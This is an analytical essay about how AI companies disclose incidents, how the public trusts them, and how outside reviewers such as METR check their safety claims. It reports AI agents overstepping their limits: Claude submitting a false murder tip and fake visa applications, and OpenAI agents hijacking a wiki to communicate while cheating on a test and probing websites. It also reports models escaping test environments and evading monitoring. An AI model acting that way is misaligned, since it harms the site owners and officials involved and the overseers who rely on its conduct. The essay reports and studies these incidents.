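Anthropic was slower to discover what Claude had been doing on government websites. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched a description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but hadn't told it not to submit forms.

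ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police described the 81-day delay as two months and called it "unacceptable". Detectives never saw the tip because it had ended up in spam.

Anthropic didn't know about the incident for the first 72 of those 81 days, which is a failure of monitoring, so it could have been concealing it for at most nine days before it told the police. The police were unaware of the tip until then, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so the company deserves credit for telling them. But the police told the public first, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* carried their account before Anthropic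 published its report.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic doesn't name the organisations involved, partly because they asked not to be named and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. One of the report's categories of unintended action is "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have".

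Officials supplied the more vivid details. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the State Department said that a Claude model had sent it 20 visa applications, none of which it processed. The White House called the use of government systems "fraudulent" and told AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional". Anthropic's wording was accurate, and it was right that little harm resulted. But a reader could have read its list of categories without realising that the incidents included a false murder tip and fake visa applications.

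### What outsiders found in the logs

Several of OpenAI's accidents became public because outsiders investigated. In early September, four independent researchers reported that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it to exchange thousands of messages while cheating on a test. Within days, researchers had traced the agents to at least ten more websites according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), or at least 12 according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026). Three of the four researchers then uncovered a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers.

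Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found more cases of OpenAI's agents attacking websites. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. The agents probed websites for weaknesses while trying to fetch public data, according to *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026). Australia disclosed that one agent had accessed government information that wasn't public.

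The agents had sent some of their requests through public services that keep records, so Transluce could examine them without OpenAI's help. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used data from a Portuguese web archive and a service for scanning web addresses. They found crude, failed attempts to hack a US Department of Education site and Canada's national archives, but no case in these records where agents had obtained anything that wasn't already public.

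*OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a wider search by the security start-up Asymmetric Security found 55 targeted websites between March and September. They included the FBI's crime statistics and the Mayo Clinic, though again most of the data was public. The foundation behind Wikipedia then searched its own systems and found traces of the agents there too.

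These discoveries prove that OpenAI's public account had large gaps, but not that OpenAI knew what was missing. Altman said that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", which suggests it was still finding out. OpenAI had also volunteered some bad news, including six reports, published in September, of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. A company that doesn't know where its agents have been is in some ways more worrying than one that hides it, but it isn't guilty of concealment.

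### Tens of thousands of incidents

The largest figure came from unnamed sources. Mills (2026) reported on 26 September, in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outsiders would consider problematic. The models had bypassed restrictions, escaped from test environments or tried to avoid monitoring.

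Like any count of foiled threats, this alarming number needs a denominator. It includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most of the cases weren't known to have caused harm outside the companies. Mills also notes that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, which Anthropic had designed so that the model couldn't finish its task without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents.

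Anthropic had published the 1.5% figure itself, so it wasn't hiding that its models misbehave. Neither company had told the public the scale of the misbehaviour, or how many cases happened outside a test. Since both were still investigating, it is too early to call that omission concealment.

### Meta and the scam advertisements

In most of these cases, we have to guess what the company knew. Meta's handling of scam advertising is an exception because journalists obtained internal documents. The case is more about advertisements on Facebook and Instagram than misuse of an AI model, but it shows what kind of evidence would indicate that a company is obscuring what it knows.

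Meta has often publicised its work against scammers. In August 2025, it announced that WhatsApp had taken down 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of the year. That November, the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to one document, its platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

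The documents also described how Meta limited its own enforcement. It banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged suspected scammers below that threshold higher prices instead. This was supposed to discourage them, but Meta also earned money from those who paid. In the first half of 2025, managers barred the team vetting advertisers from taking any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

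Meta replied that the documents gave "a selective view", and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. It said the true figure was lower but didn't provide it. It also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that it had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far in 2025.

The 134 million and the 15 billion aren't comparable, because the first is a number of advertisements and the second is the number of times people saw them. The fall in reports is better evidence of progress, although people may also stop reporting scams if they think nobody will act. Meta could have settled much of the argument by publishing its corrected revenue estimate.

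The first two conditions clearly hold. Meta had a rough estimate of what it earned from scams, and it published the takedowns without the estimate. Evidence for the third came at the end of December, when Reuters reported how Meta had responded to pressure from regulators in Japan. Staff worked out which words and celebrities' names people were searching for in Meta's public library of advertisements. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up, so that regulators and journalists would find fewer.

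Meta argued that a cleaner library meant fewer scams, because deleting a scam from the library also removed it from Meta's platforms. That is true of the advertisements it deleted. But if staff chose which ones to delete by guessing what a regulator would search for, the library no longer gave a fair picture of the advertisements that remained.

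## Do these announcements make the public trust the companies?

Meta's staff tidied the advertising library because they expected regulators and journalists to judge the company by it. AI companies may hope that people will judge them by the threats they say they have stopped. But "trust" can mean trusting a company to behave well, trusting its product, or feeling less need for the government to regulate it. An announcement could affect one of these without affecting the others. For example, a bank manager might read that Anthropic had stopped a hacker, buy Claude for the bank, and still want tougher laws for Anthropic.

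Americans already seem to distinguish AI products from the companies that make them. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) includes figures from the polling firm Morning Consult on net trust, the share of people who trust a brand to do the right thing minus the share who don't. In spring 2026, ChatGPT's net trust in the United States was 18 points, about twice that of its maker, OpenAI.

People also use AI without trusting it. The share of Americans who said they used chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The share who did not trust AI at all also rose, from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. A company's growing sales are therefore poor evidence that its safety announcements have made people trust it.

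### What people tell pollsters

Poll results depend a lot on the wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American attitudes to AI. In a recent Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Another 37% chose the middle answer, and many of them would have had to pick a side if the survey hadn't offered one. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

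Few Americans credit AI companies with good intentions. In a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May 2026, 13% agreed that American AI companies "are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products", and the same share thought they were upfront about risks. The other 87% did not necessarily think the companies were insincere. Even the most popular favourable statement, about making information easier to access, got only 31% agreement, and just 28% agreed that the people running the companies were untrustworthy.

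Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes closer to the accusation of regulatory capture. In June, the polling firm asked 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry:

- 43% said the proposals were primarily designed to benefit the companies;
- 15% said public interest and self-interest motivated them equally;
- 9% said they were primarily designed to protect the public;
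- 33% were not sure.

The question was about lobbying, though, and a person who suspects Anthropic's motives in Washington may still believe that it banned a spy.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey taken during Anthropic's dispute with the US government over Fable 5. In it, 30% trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, and 14% trusted Anthropic more. Most of the rest said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. But in Morning Consult's poll a month earlier, which asked whom people trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies had a net score of −14, higher than the federal government's −28. Both results can be right, since someone may want officials to inspect an AI model without wanting them to use it.

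Other polls suggest that Americans don't want companies to police themselves. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four respondents said technology firms weren't doing enough to prevent harm. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that likely voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute is an advocacy group, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found 86% support for independent safety standards.

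More than two years of threat reports have not persuaded most Americans that the industry can be left alone. We can't tell from these polls whether people would trust the companies even less without the reports.

### Why trends in trust don't reveal their cause

Morning Consult also tracks how trust in each brand changes. The table shows American opinion in March and April 2026 and the change in net trust from April 2025 to April 2026.

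| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Change in net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5 |

The changes in trust don't show that Anthropic's candour about GTG-1002 earned it trust, or that OpenAI lost trust because it published threat reports more often than Anthropic. Much else happened in those twelve months. Laughlin notes that trust in the industry began to fall in late 2025, amid headlines about layoffs blamed on AI, deepfakes, and chatbots' involvement in mental-health crises. Gemini may have gained trust just because it belongs to Google, which people already knew.

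The reports look even less likely to be the main cause when countries are compared. Over the year, net trust in ChatGPT rose by 9.9 points in India and fell by 6.5 in Australia, although OpenAI published the same reports for both countries.

Some of the changes may be due to chance. Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. Even with 5,000 in both Aprils, chance could easily move Anthropic's score by two points in either direction, and OpenAI's by nearly three. Gemini's gain is large enough to be more convincing.

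Most Americans (73%) have no opinion of Anthropic. If another 5% of Americans formed one, and split between trust and distrust in the same proportions as those who already had an opinion, Anthropic's net trust would rise by about 1.5 points, roughly the gain in the table, without anyone changing their mind. Most Americans have probably never read an Anthropic threat report, so the figures mainly reflect how few people the company has reached. Those without an opinion could also form one quickly if a scandal made Anthropic a household name.

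Opinion can shift a lot in a month for no obvious reason. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. September's news included Anthropic's long threat report and OpenAI's decision to delay a model, but also the discovery that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. It is therefore hard to credit the improvement to any particular announcement.

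### Does voluntary action weaken support for regulation?

If safety announcements reduce the demand for regulation by building trust, people who trust AI companies should want less regulation. The evidence is mixed. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 American survey and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI development or banning some systems. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI "requires regulation". The results may differ partly because the questions did, since someone can trust a company and oppose banning its product but still think it needs some rules.

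Even a consistent link wouldn't show that trust reduces the demand for regulation, since people who dislike regulation in general may be more willing to trust companies. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people see. Verasight's June survey included a simple experiment about a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Support was 69% among people who read an anonymous version and 64% among those who read that Senator Bernie Sanders had suggested it. The two groups were otherwise alike on average, so his name probably reduced support.

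The experiments most relevant to voluntary safety measures come from environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can head off strict laws by restraining themselves a little. They asked voters, environmental activists and government officials how much they supported measures such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary alternative and asked again. Versions of the alternative differed in whether companies promised containers with 70% or 30% recycled content, and in whether all or only half of the companies in the industry took part.

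Modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups. The number of companies that joined mattered more than how much they promised. Malhotra (2019) describes simulations in which supporters of regulation prevailed 68% of the time when companies did nothing. That fell to 16% when every company made a weak promise and 4% when every company made a demanding one. He concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

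If AI works the same way, a threat report from one company should do little to weaken support for regulation, while a vague joint pledge from all the large developers could weaken it a lot. But a threat report, unlike a promise about plastic, also tells readers about a danger. Somebody who learns that spies used Claude to rob companies may want more regulation, even if Anthropic banned them quickly. Some experimental evidence from outside AI suggests that announcements of better corporate practices can increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics.

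*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested whether accusing companies of greenwashing restores demand for regulation among 2,112 Swiss adults of voting age. Some read that retailers or car importers were voluntarily reducing their environmental damage, others read the same claims followed by an accusation of greenwashing, and a third group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. The accusation made people think less of the companies' efforts but changed their views on regulation only modestly. Similarly, convincing people that an AI company's threat reports are public relations may not lead them to demand a law.

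Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran the closest experiment about AI itself. They randomly gave 2,142 Americans a message about AI's environmental benefits, one about its environmental harms, or no message. The positive message moved people's opinion of AI's effect on the environment by about 21 points on a 200-point scale, but reduced support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only 4.2 points on a scale of the same length.

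The claim in the paper's abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation is stronger than the main result justifies. If the messages had no effect, chance would produce a fall at least as large as the one observed about 7% of the time, which is above the 5% limit the researchers had set. The version attributed to a news outlet did produce a significant fall, of 6 points, but the version attributed to a scientist didn't. The negative message increased support for regulation by 5.4 points, which was also significant.

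The good news therefore changed people's beliefs a lot, but had only a small and uncertain effect on what they wanted the government to do. It also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although the message was mostly about saving energy in buildings, so good publicity about one use of AI may help to sell another. People might have been more sceptical if the message had come from OpenAI rather than from a scientist or a journalist.

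### Getting the bad news out first

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals their own wrongdoing before anyone else does. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which people who confessed first seemed more trustworthy or credible than those exposed by someone else.

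They then ran six experiments on what a confession should contain. In the main one, 201 Canadian students read about Brian, an anti-corruption politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from Brian. In some versions, Brian also explained why he was confessing or how his team had found the problem. Across the six experiments, these explanations made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert.

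Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had broken into real organisations resembled the fuller confession by Brian, the politician, because the company explained that it had searched its own test records. If the finding carries over, readers should have found Anthropic more honest, but no better at running tests, than if a victim had exposed it. However, people may judge a company worth many billions more harshly than a politician.

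*Softening the blow* (2013), which tested companies directly, found that some companies considerably reduced the damage from bad news by disclosing it themselves, but that doing so made no difference for companies with good reputations. The AI industry has a bad reputation, so AI companies may gain more than most from disclosing bad news themselves. The effect on Anthropic is harder to predict because it has hardly any reputation among the general public.

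This research weakens the argument that a company must be sincere when it discloses something damaging to itself. Disclosure may do less damage than waiting for a journalist to find out, so a purely selfish company would sometimes disclose too. Disclosure is still better evidence of honesty when the company had little reason to fear exposure.

### The missing experiment

There doesn't seem to be any published experiment on whether announcements of foiled threats make people trust AI companies. It wouldn't be especially difficult to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of five texts:

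- an article about something unrelated;
- a short threat report in which an AI company says it banned a hacker, with no details anyone could check;
- the same report with technical traces and confirmation from another company;
- the short report with an estimate of how many hackers the company missed;
- the short report followed by a critic who calls it marketing.

The researchers would then ask separately whether people trusted the company, whether they would use its product, and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. They should also ask how dangerous people thought AI was, because a report might reassure some readers and alarm others, and the two effects on support for regulation could cancel out. To have a good chance of detecting a change of five percentage points, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in all.

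The most interesting comparison would be between the short report and the one with evidence. If both raised trust equally, companies would have little public-relations reason to publish anything that can be checked. If the estimate of missed hackers cancelled the gain in trust, that would help explain why nobody publishes one. The researchers should repeat the questions a few weeks later, because opinions formed by reading one page may not last. They should also test a famous company and an invented one, to see how much the results depend on reputation.

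Even this experiment would exaggerate the effect on the general public, because it would make people read something that most of them never see.

### The public may not be the audience

An announcement that the public ignores can still benefit a company if it impresses a few important people. Innes and Sam (2008) studied an American programme in which more than 1,200 firms pledged to cut their emissions of 17 toxic pollutants further than the law required. They found evidence that regulators rewarded firms for joining by scrutinising them less, and that firms joined partly because they expected this. Pollution also fell, so the programme was not a sham, despite the firms' self-interest.

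Officials who read threat reports may likewise come to see an AI company as a partner and go easier on it. In the study by Malhotra and colleagues, modest voluntary measures swayed officials as well as voters and activists. But goodwill has limits. The government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 even though the company had spent years cultivating a reputation for safety.

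Business customers are another audience, and national polls are a poor guide to what they think. In Morning Consult's May survey, people earning at least $100,000 trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly by a net 11 points, while those earning under $50,000 distrusted them by a net 22. The executives who sign large software contracts mostly belong to the richer group, and they are much more likely than the average American to have heard of Anthropic. Investors also have more reason than most people to read the reports, because they have money at stake. Researchers would have to run the experiment on officials, software buyers and fund managers to find out whether the announcements increase their trust, and these groups are much harder to recruit than ordinary adults.

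## What do outsiders find when they check companies' safety claims?

Officials, software buyers and fund managers rarely have time to check an AI company's safety claims themselves, so they often rely on outsiders who examine its whole record. These outsiders may compare the company's promises with its conduct, grade it on a report card, assess whether its evidence supports its conclusions, or study the wording of its documents. Those who use any of these four methods have trouble distinguishing a company that is safe from one that just talks a lot about safety.

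### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, share information about risks, and protect unreleased models from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about three-quarters.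 The whole team discussed the rest.

OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, and the average was about 53%. Companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment. The paper gives two averages for it, 17% and 22.9%. The lower one must be right, because with eleven zeros and no full marks the average couldn't exceed 21%.

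The main weakness is that the scores depend on what companies published, although only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company that guards its weights well would score zero if it kept its methods secret, which it might do to avoid helping thieves, while describing excellent security that doesn't exist would earn full marks.

The scoring was also generous in places. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made pictures and sound, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce them. Anthropic got all four of these points, although Claude generated neither pictures nor sound. Without those questions, OpenAI scores 81%, Anthropic 77% and Google 73%, so the order at the top doesn't change. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child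 sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit helpful steps even when a company also did something that contradicted them.

A high score doesn't show that the promise changed what a company does. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, well above the average for those that signed later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better.

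### Promises that change

Companies can also rewrite their safety frameworks, the policies that several have published on which risks they test for and what they will do if they find them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic had promised to pause whatever its rivals did, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending partly on the competition. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

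The companies have a serious argument for making their pledges depend on what competitors do, because a careful developer that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. But they already had competitors when they made the original pledges, so they could have included that condition from the start. By leaving it out, they got credit for a firmer promise than they were prepared to keep.

Rewriting promises also makes a company's record harder to score, because a company that promised to pause can change that promise first and then carry on without breaking it. Researchers therefore need to compare a company's current framework with earlier versions as well as with what the company does.

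When a company changes a safety promise, outsiders have to read both versions to find out whether the new one is looser, stricter or just clearer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for example, describes updated thresholds for models that automate AI research and for models that help develop new biological and chemical weapons.

### A C+ for the best company

The *AI Safety Index* is the most ambitious of the report cards. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered public documents, news reports and companies' answers to a survey, which only five of the nine returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades.

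| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B− | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B− | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D | C− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | D− | F |
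| Mistral | F (0.33) | D− | F | F |

"Existential safety" here means a company's plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. OpenAI missed an overall C+ by 0.02 points, though one passage of the index lists its grade as C+.

Companies earn credit for threat reports under information sharing, which includes an indicator on reporting serious incidents. The institute's evidence sheet for reviewers listed nine publications from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, including the one on GTG-1002. For Google, it listed only the January 2025 analysis and omitted three later editions published before the June deadline. The index also named OpenAI's regular misuse reports as one of the company's three main signs of progress. The same evidence sheet recorded that OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body of an incident.

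These reports can't have made much difference to the overall grade. The indicator is one of ten in an area that counts for a sixth of the grade, so with equal weights it would count for one-sixtieth. Moving from an F to an A on it would then add less than 0.07 points to the overall grade. The reviewers were free to give it more weight, but a company couldn't raise its overall grade from a C to a B by publishing more reports about hackers.

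The Future of Life Institute's index as a whole rewards disclosure more than safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grades for information sharing, and one indicator gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume companies' official reports are true. It also can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one with good practices that it doesn't publish.

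However, a company can publish a safety framework and still fail, as xAI did. On current harms, an area that includes tests by outside researchers and a record of public incidents, reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot had produced child sexual abuse material on a large scale. Some disclosures that earn credit are also useful in themselves, because outsiders need to know about a safety test before they can criticise it.

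The grades are already somewhat out of date. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the reviewers didn't know about the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models that became known between July and September. One reviewer had already complained of "safety-washing" by companies that present their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

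### Does the evidence support the conclusion?

A more demanding method is to check whether a company's argument for a model's safety holds up. AI companies usually publish a report describing their safety tests with each major model. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) asked whether three of these reports gave enough detail for other experts to judge the tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025.

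They used STREAM, a checklist of what a report should disclose about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. At least two analysts usually assessed each test separately, then all three authors settled any disagreements and invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in at least one of the three reports. No report included a sample question, a full account of how the testers had tried to get the model to perform its best, or a clear statement of what result would have changed the company's mind.

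Companies' reports can omit details that change how a result should be read. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the others. One of these comparisons was unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its predecessor, o1. On a harder version, which the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's result was true, but it hid an improvement in the kind of knowledge the test was meant to detect.

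STREAM can't show whether a model is safe, because a company could meet every criterion while describing a dangerous model. It also covers only one kind of test. Reed and colleagues deliberately chose three of the most detailed reports available, so their findings probably make the industry look better than it is.

In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that companies published test results without explaining why those results meant that a model was safe. OpenAI reported that o3 had matched or beaten experts on three of its four biology tests, then concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats. It didn't explain what result would have led it to conclude that a model could provide that help.

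Stein-Perlman also thought companies underestimated their models by testing them badly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and on one set the model's score rose from 5% to 100%.

Yet AI Lab Watch adds that Meta's model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta had reached the right conclusion for a bad reason. The chief weakness of this method is that finding a flaw in a company's argument doesn't prove that its model is dangerous. It does mean that nobody should rely on the argument for the next, more capable model.

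Anthropic's August 2026 report partly answers Stein-Perlman. It breaks the case for safety on misalignment risk into numbered claims and lists ways the case could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review of the argument by Claude.

Anthropic's risk report also contains some embarrassing facts. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post by Mowshowitz on his Substack, thezvi, devotes a section to an episode involving "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". A report that explains its reasoning and admits such things deserves credit for giving outsiders much more to criticise.

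### The right answer for the wrong reasons

METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic asked to investigate Claude's break-ins, criticised the company's risk report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less faith in its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

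Both sides agreed that the risk was low, but their disagreement matters because the reason for the low risk affects whether it will last. On METR's reading, it depends on the limits of Anthropic's current models, so the company's reassurance could stop being true as its models improve.

The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Because of those examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, whatever Anthropic's reasons for leaving the examples out.

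METR has reached similar verdicts on Anthropic's claims about automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a company doesn't recognise that its models have crossed a threshold, it may take precautions later than it promised to.

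### What embedded assessors can see

METR could reach these conclusions because it had information that the public doesn't. For a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. For the November review, METR also had extensive internal data.

Dario Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had such access. OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, the lab that had exposed attacks on websites by OpenAI's agents. An embedded assessor could read internal messages, question engineers and examine how a company trains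 its models, so it may find problems that the company hadn't thought to report. But each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope and may miss problems outside it.

Companies keep some control over what assessors publish:

- Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review entirely, which METR agreed to before the new arrangements. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments.
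- Anthropic can't veto reports by the six embedded METR staff, but can require narrow redactions.
- OpenAI can remove confidential information from its assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.

Redactions are less worrying when readers know about them. In November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. A veto over publication is worse, because the public may never learn that a review existed. Readers can see that Anthropic allowed a critical review to be published in October, but they can't tell how many reviews, if any, companies have blocked.

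Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accounting rules would probably bar many people with such ties from auditing companies where their friends work.

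Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal authority. It can only publish what it finds and hope that somebody acts. The charge that METR is close to Anthropic is also fair. But METR disputed Anthropic's reasoning in verdicts it published in February, October and November, which suggests that it doesn't just tell the company what it wants to hear.

### Grading the words

Other researchers look only at the companies' language. De and colleagues, whose study came up earlier, read 75 safety documents from three chatbot makers. They found that the companies divided responsibility among themselves, users and governments without making clear who would answer for a failure. The documents described risks as broad and urgent, and presented the companies' own testing, monitoring and internal committees as the remedy. De and colleagues conclude that this framing makes the companies look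 like active guardians while limiting outside oversight.

That description fits Microsoft's promise to tell the public about its actions "as appropriate". But the method relies heavily on interpretation. De and colleagues include equal access and inclusion in their definition of safety, so they may see a company that writes mostly about biological weapons as evasive, while someone with a narrower definition may see it as focused.

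Automated grading is less subjective, or at least more consistent. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used an AI model to classify what 1,362 companies listed in Britain had written about AI in 9,821 annual reports. These were mostly ordinary businesses, not AI developers. The model gave each passage one of three grades:

- boilerplate, such as a remark that AI "may impact our business";
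- moderate, if the passage names a particular risk, such as new regulation, without explaining how the company will deal with it;
- substantive, if it describes how the risk arises and gives concrete measures, such as spending £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with a new law by a stated date.

In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but the model graded only 4.3% as discussing it substantively. Only seven reports in the whole collection disclosed a harm that AI had caused. The exact shares are uncertain. Each report received the grade given to most of its passages, so several vague passages can outweigh a substantive one. Jaworski and Sutton also checked the model against labels from only one person, who revised them after seeing where the model disagreed.

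A classifier of this kind would probably rate Anthropic's account of a specific attack by GTG-1002 highly, though security researchers couldn't check it. Specific wording is easier to recognise than verifiable evidence, and companies can now use chatbots to write as much specific wording as they like.

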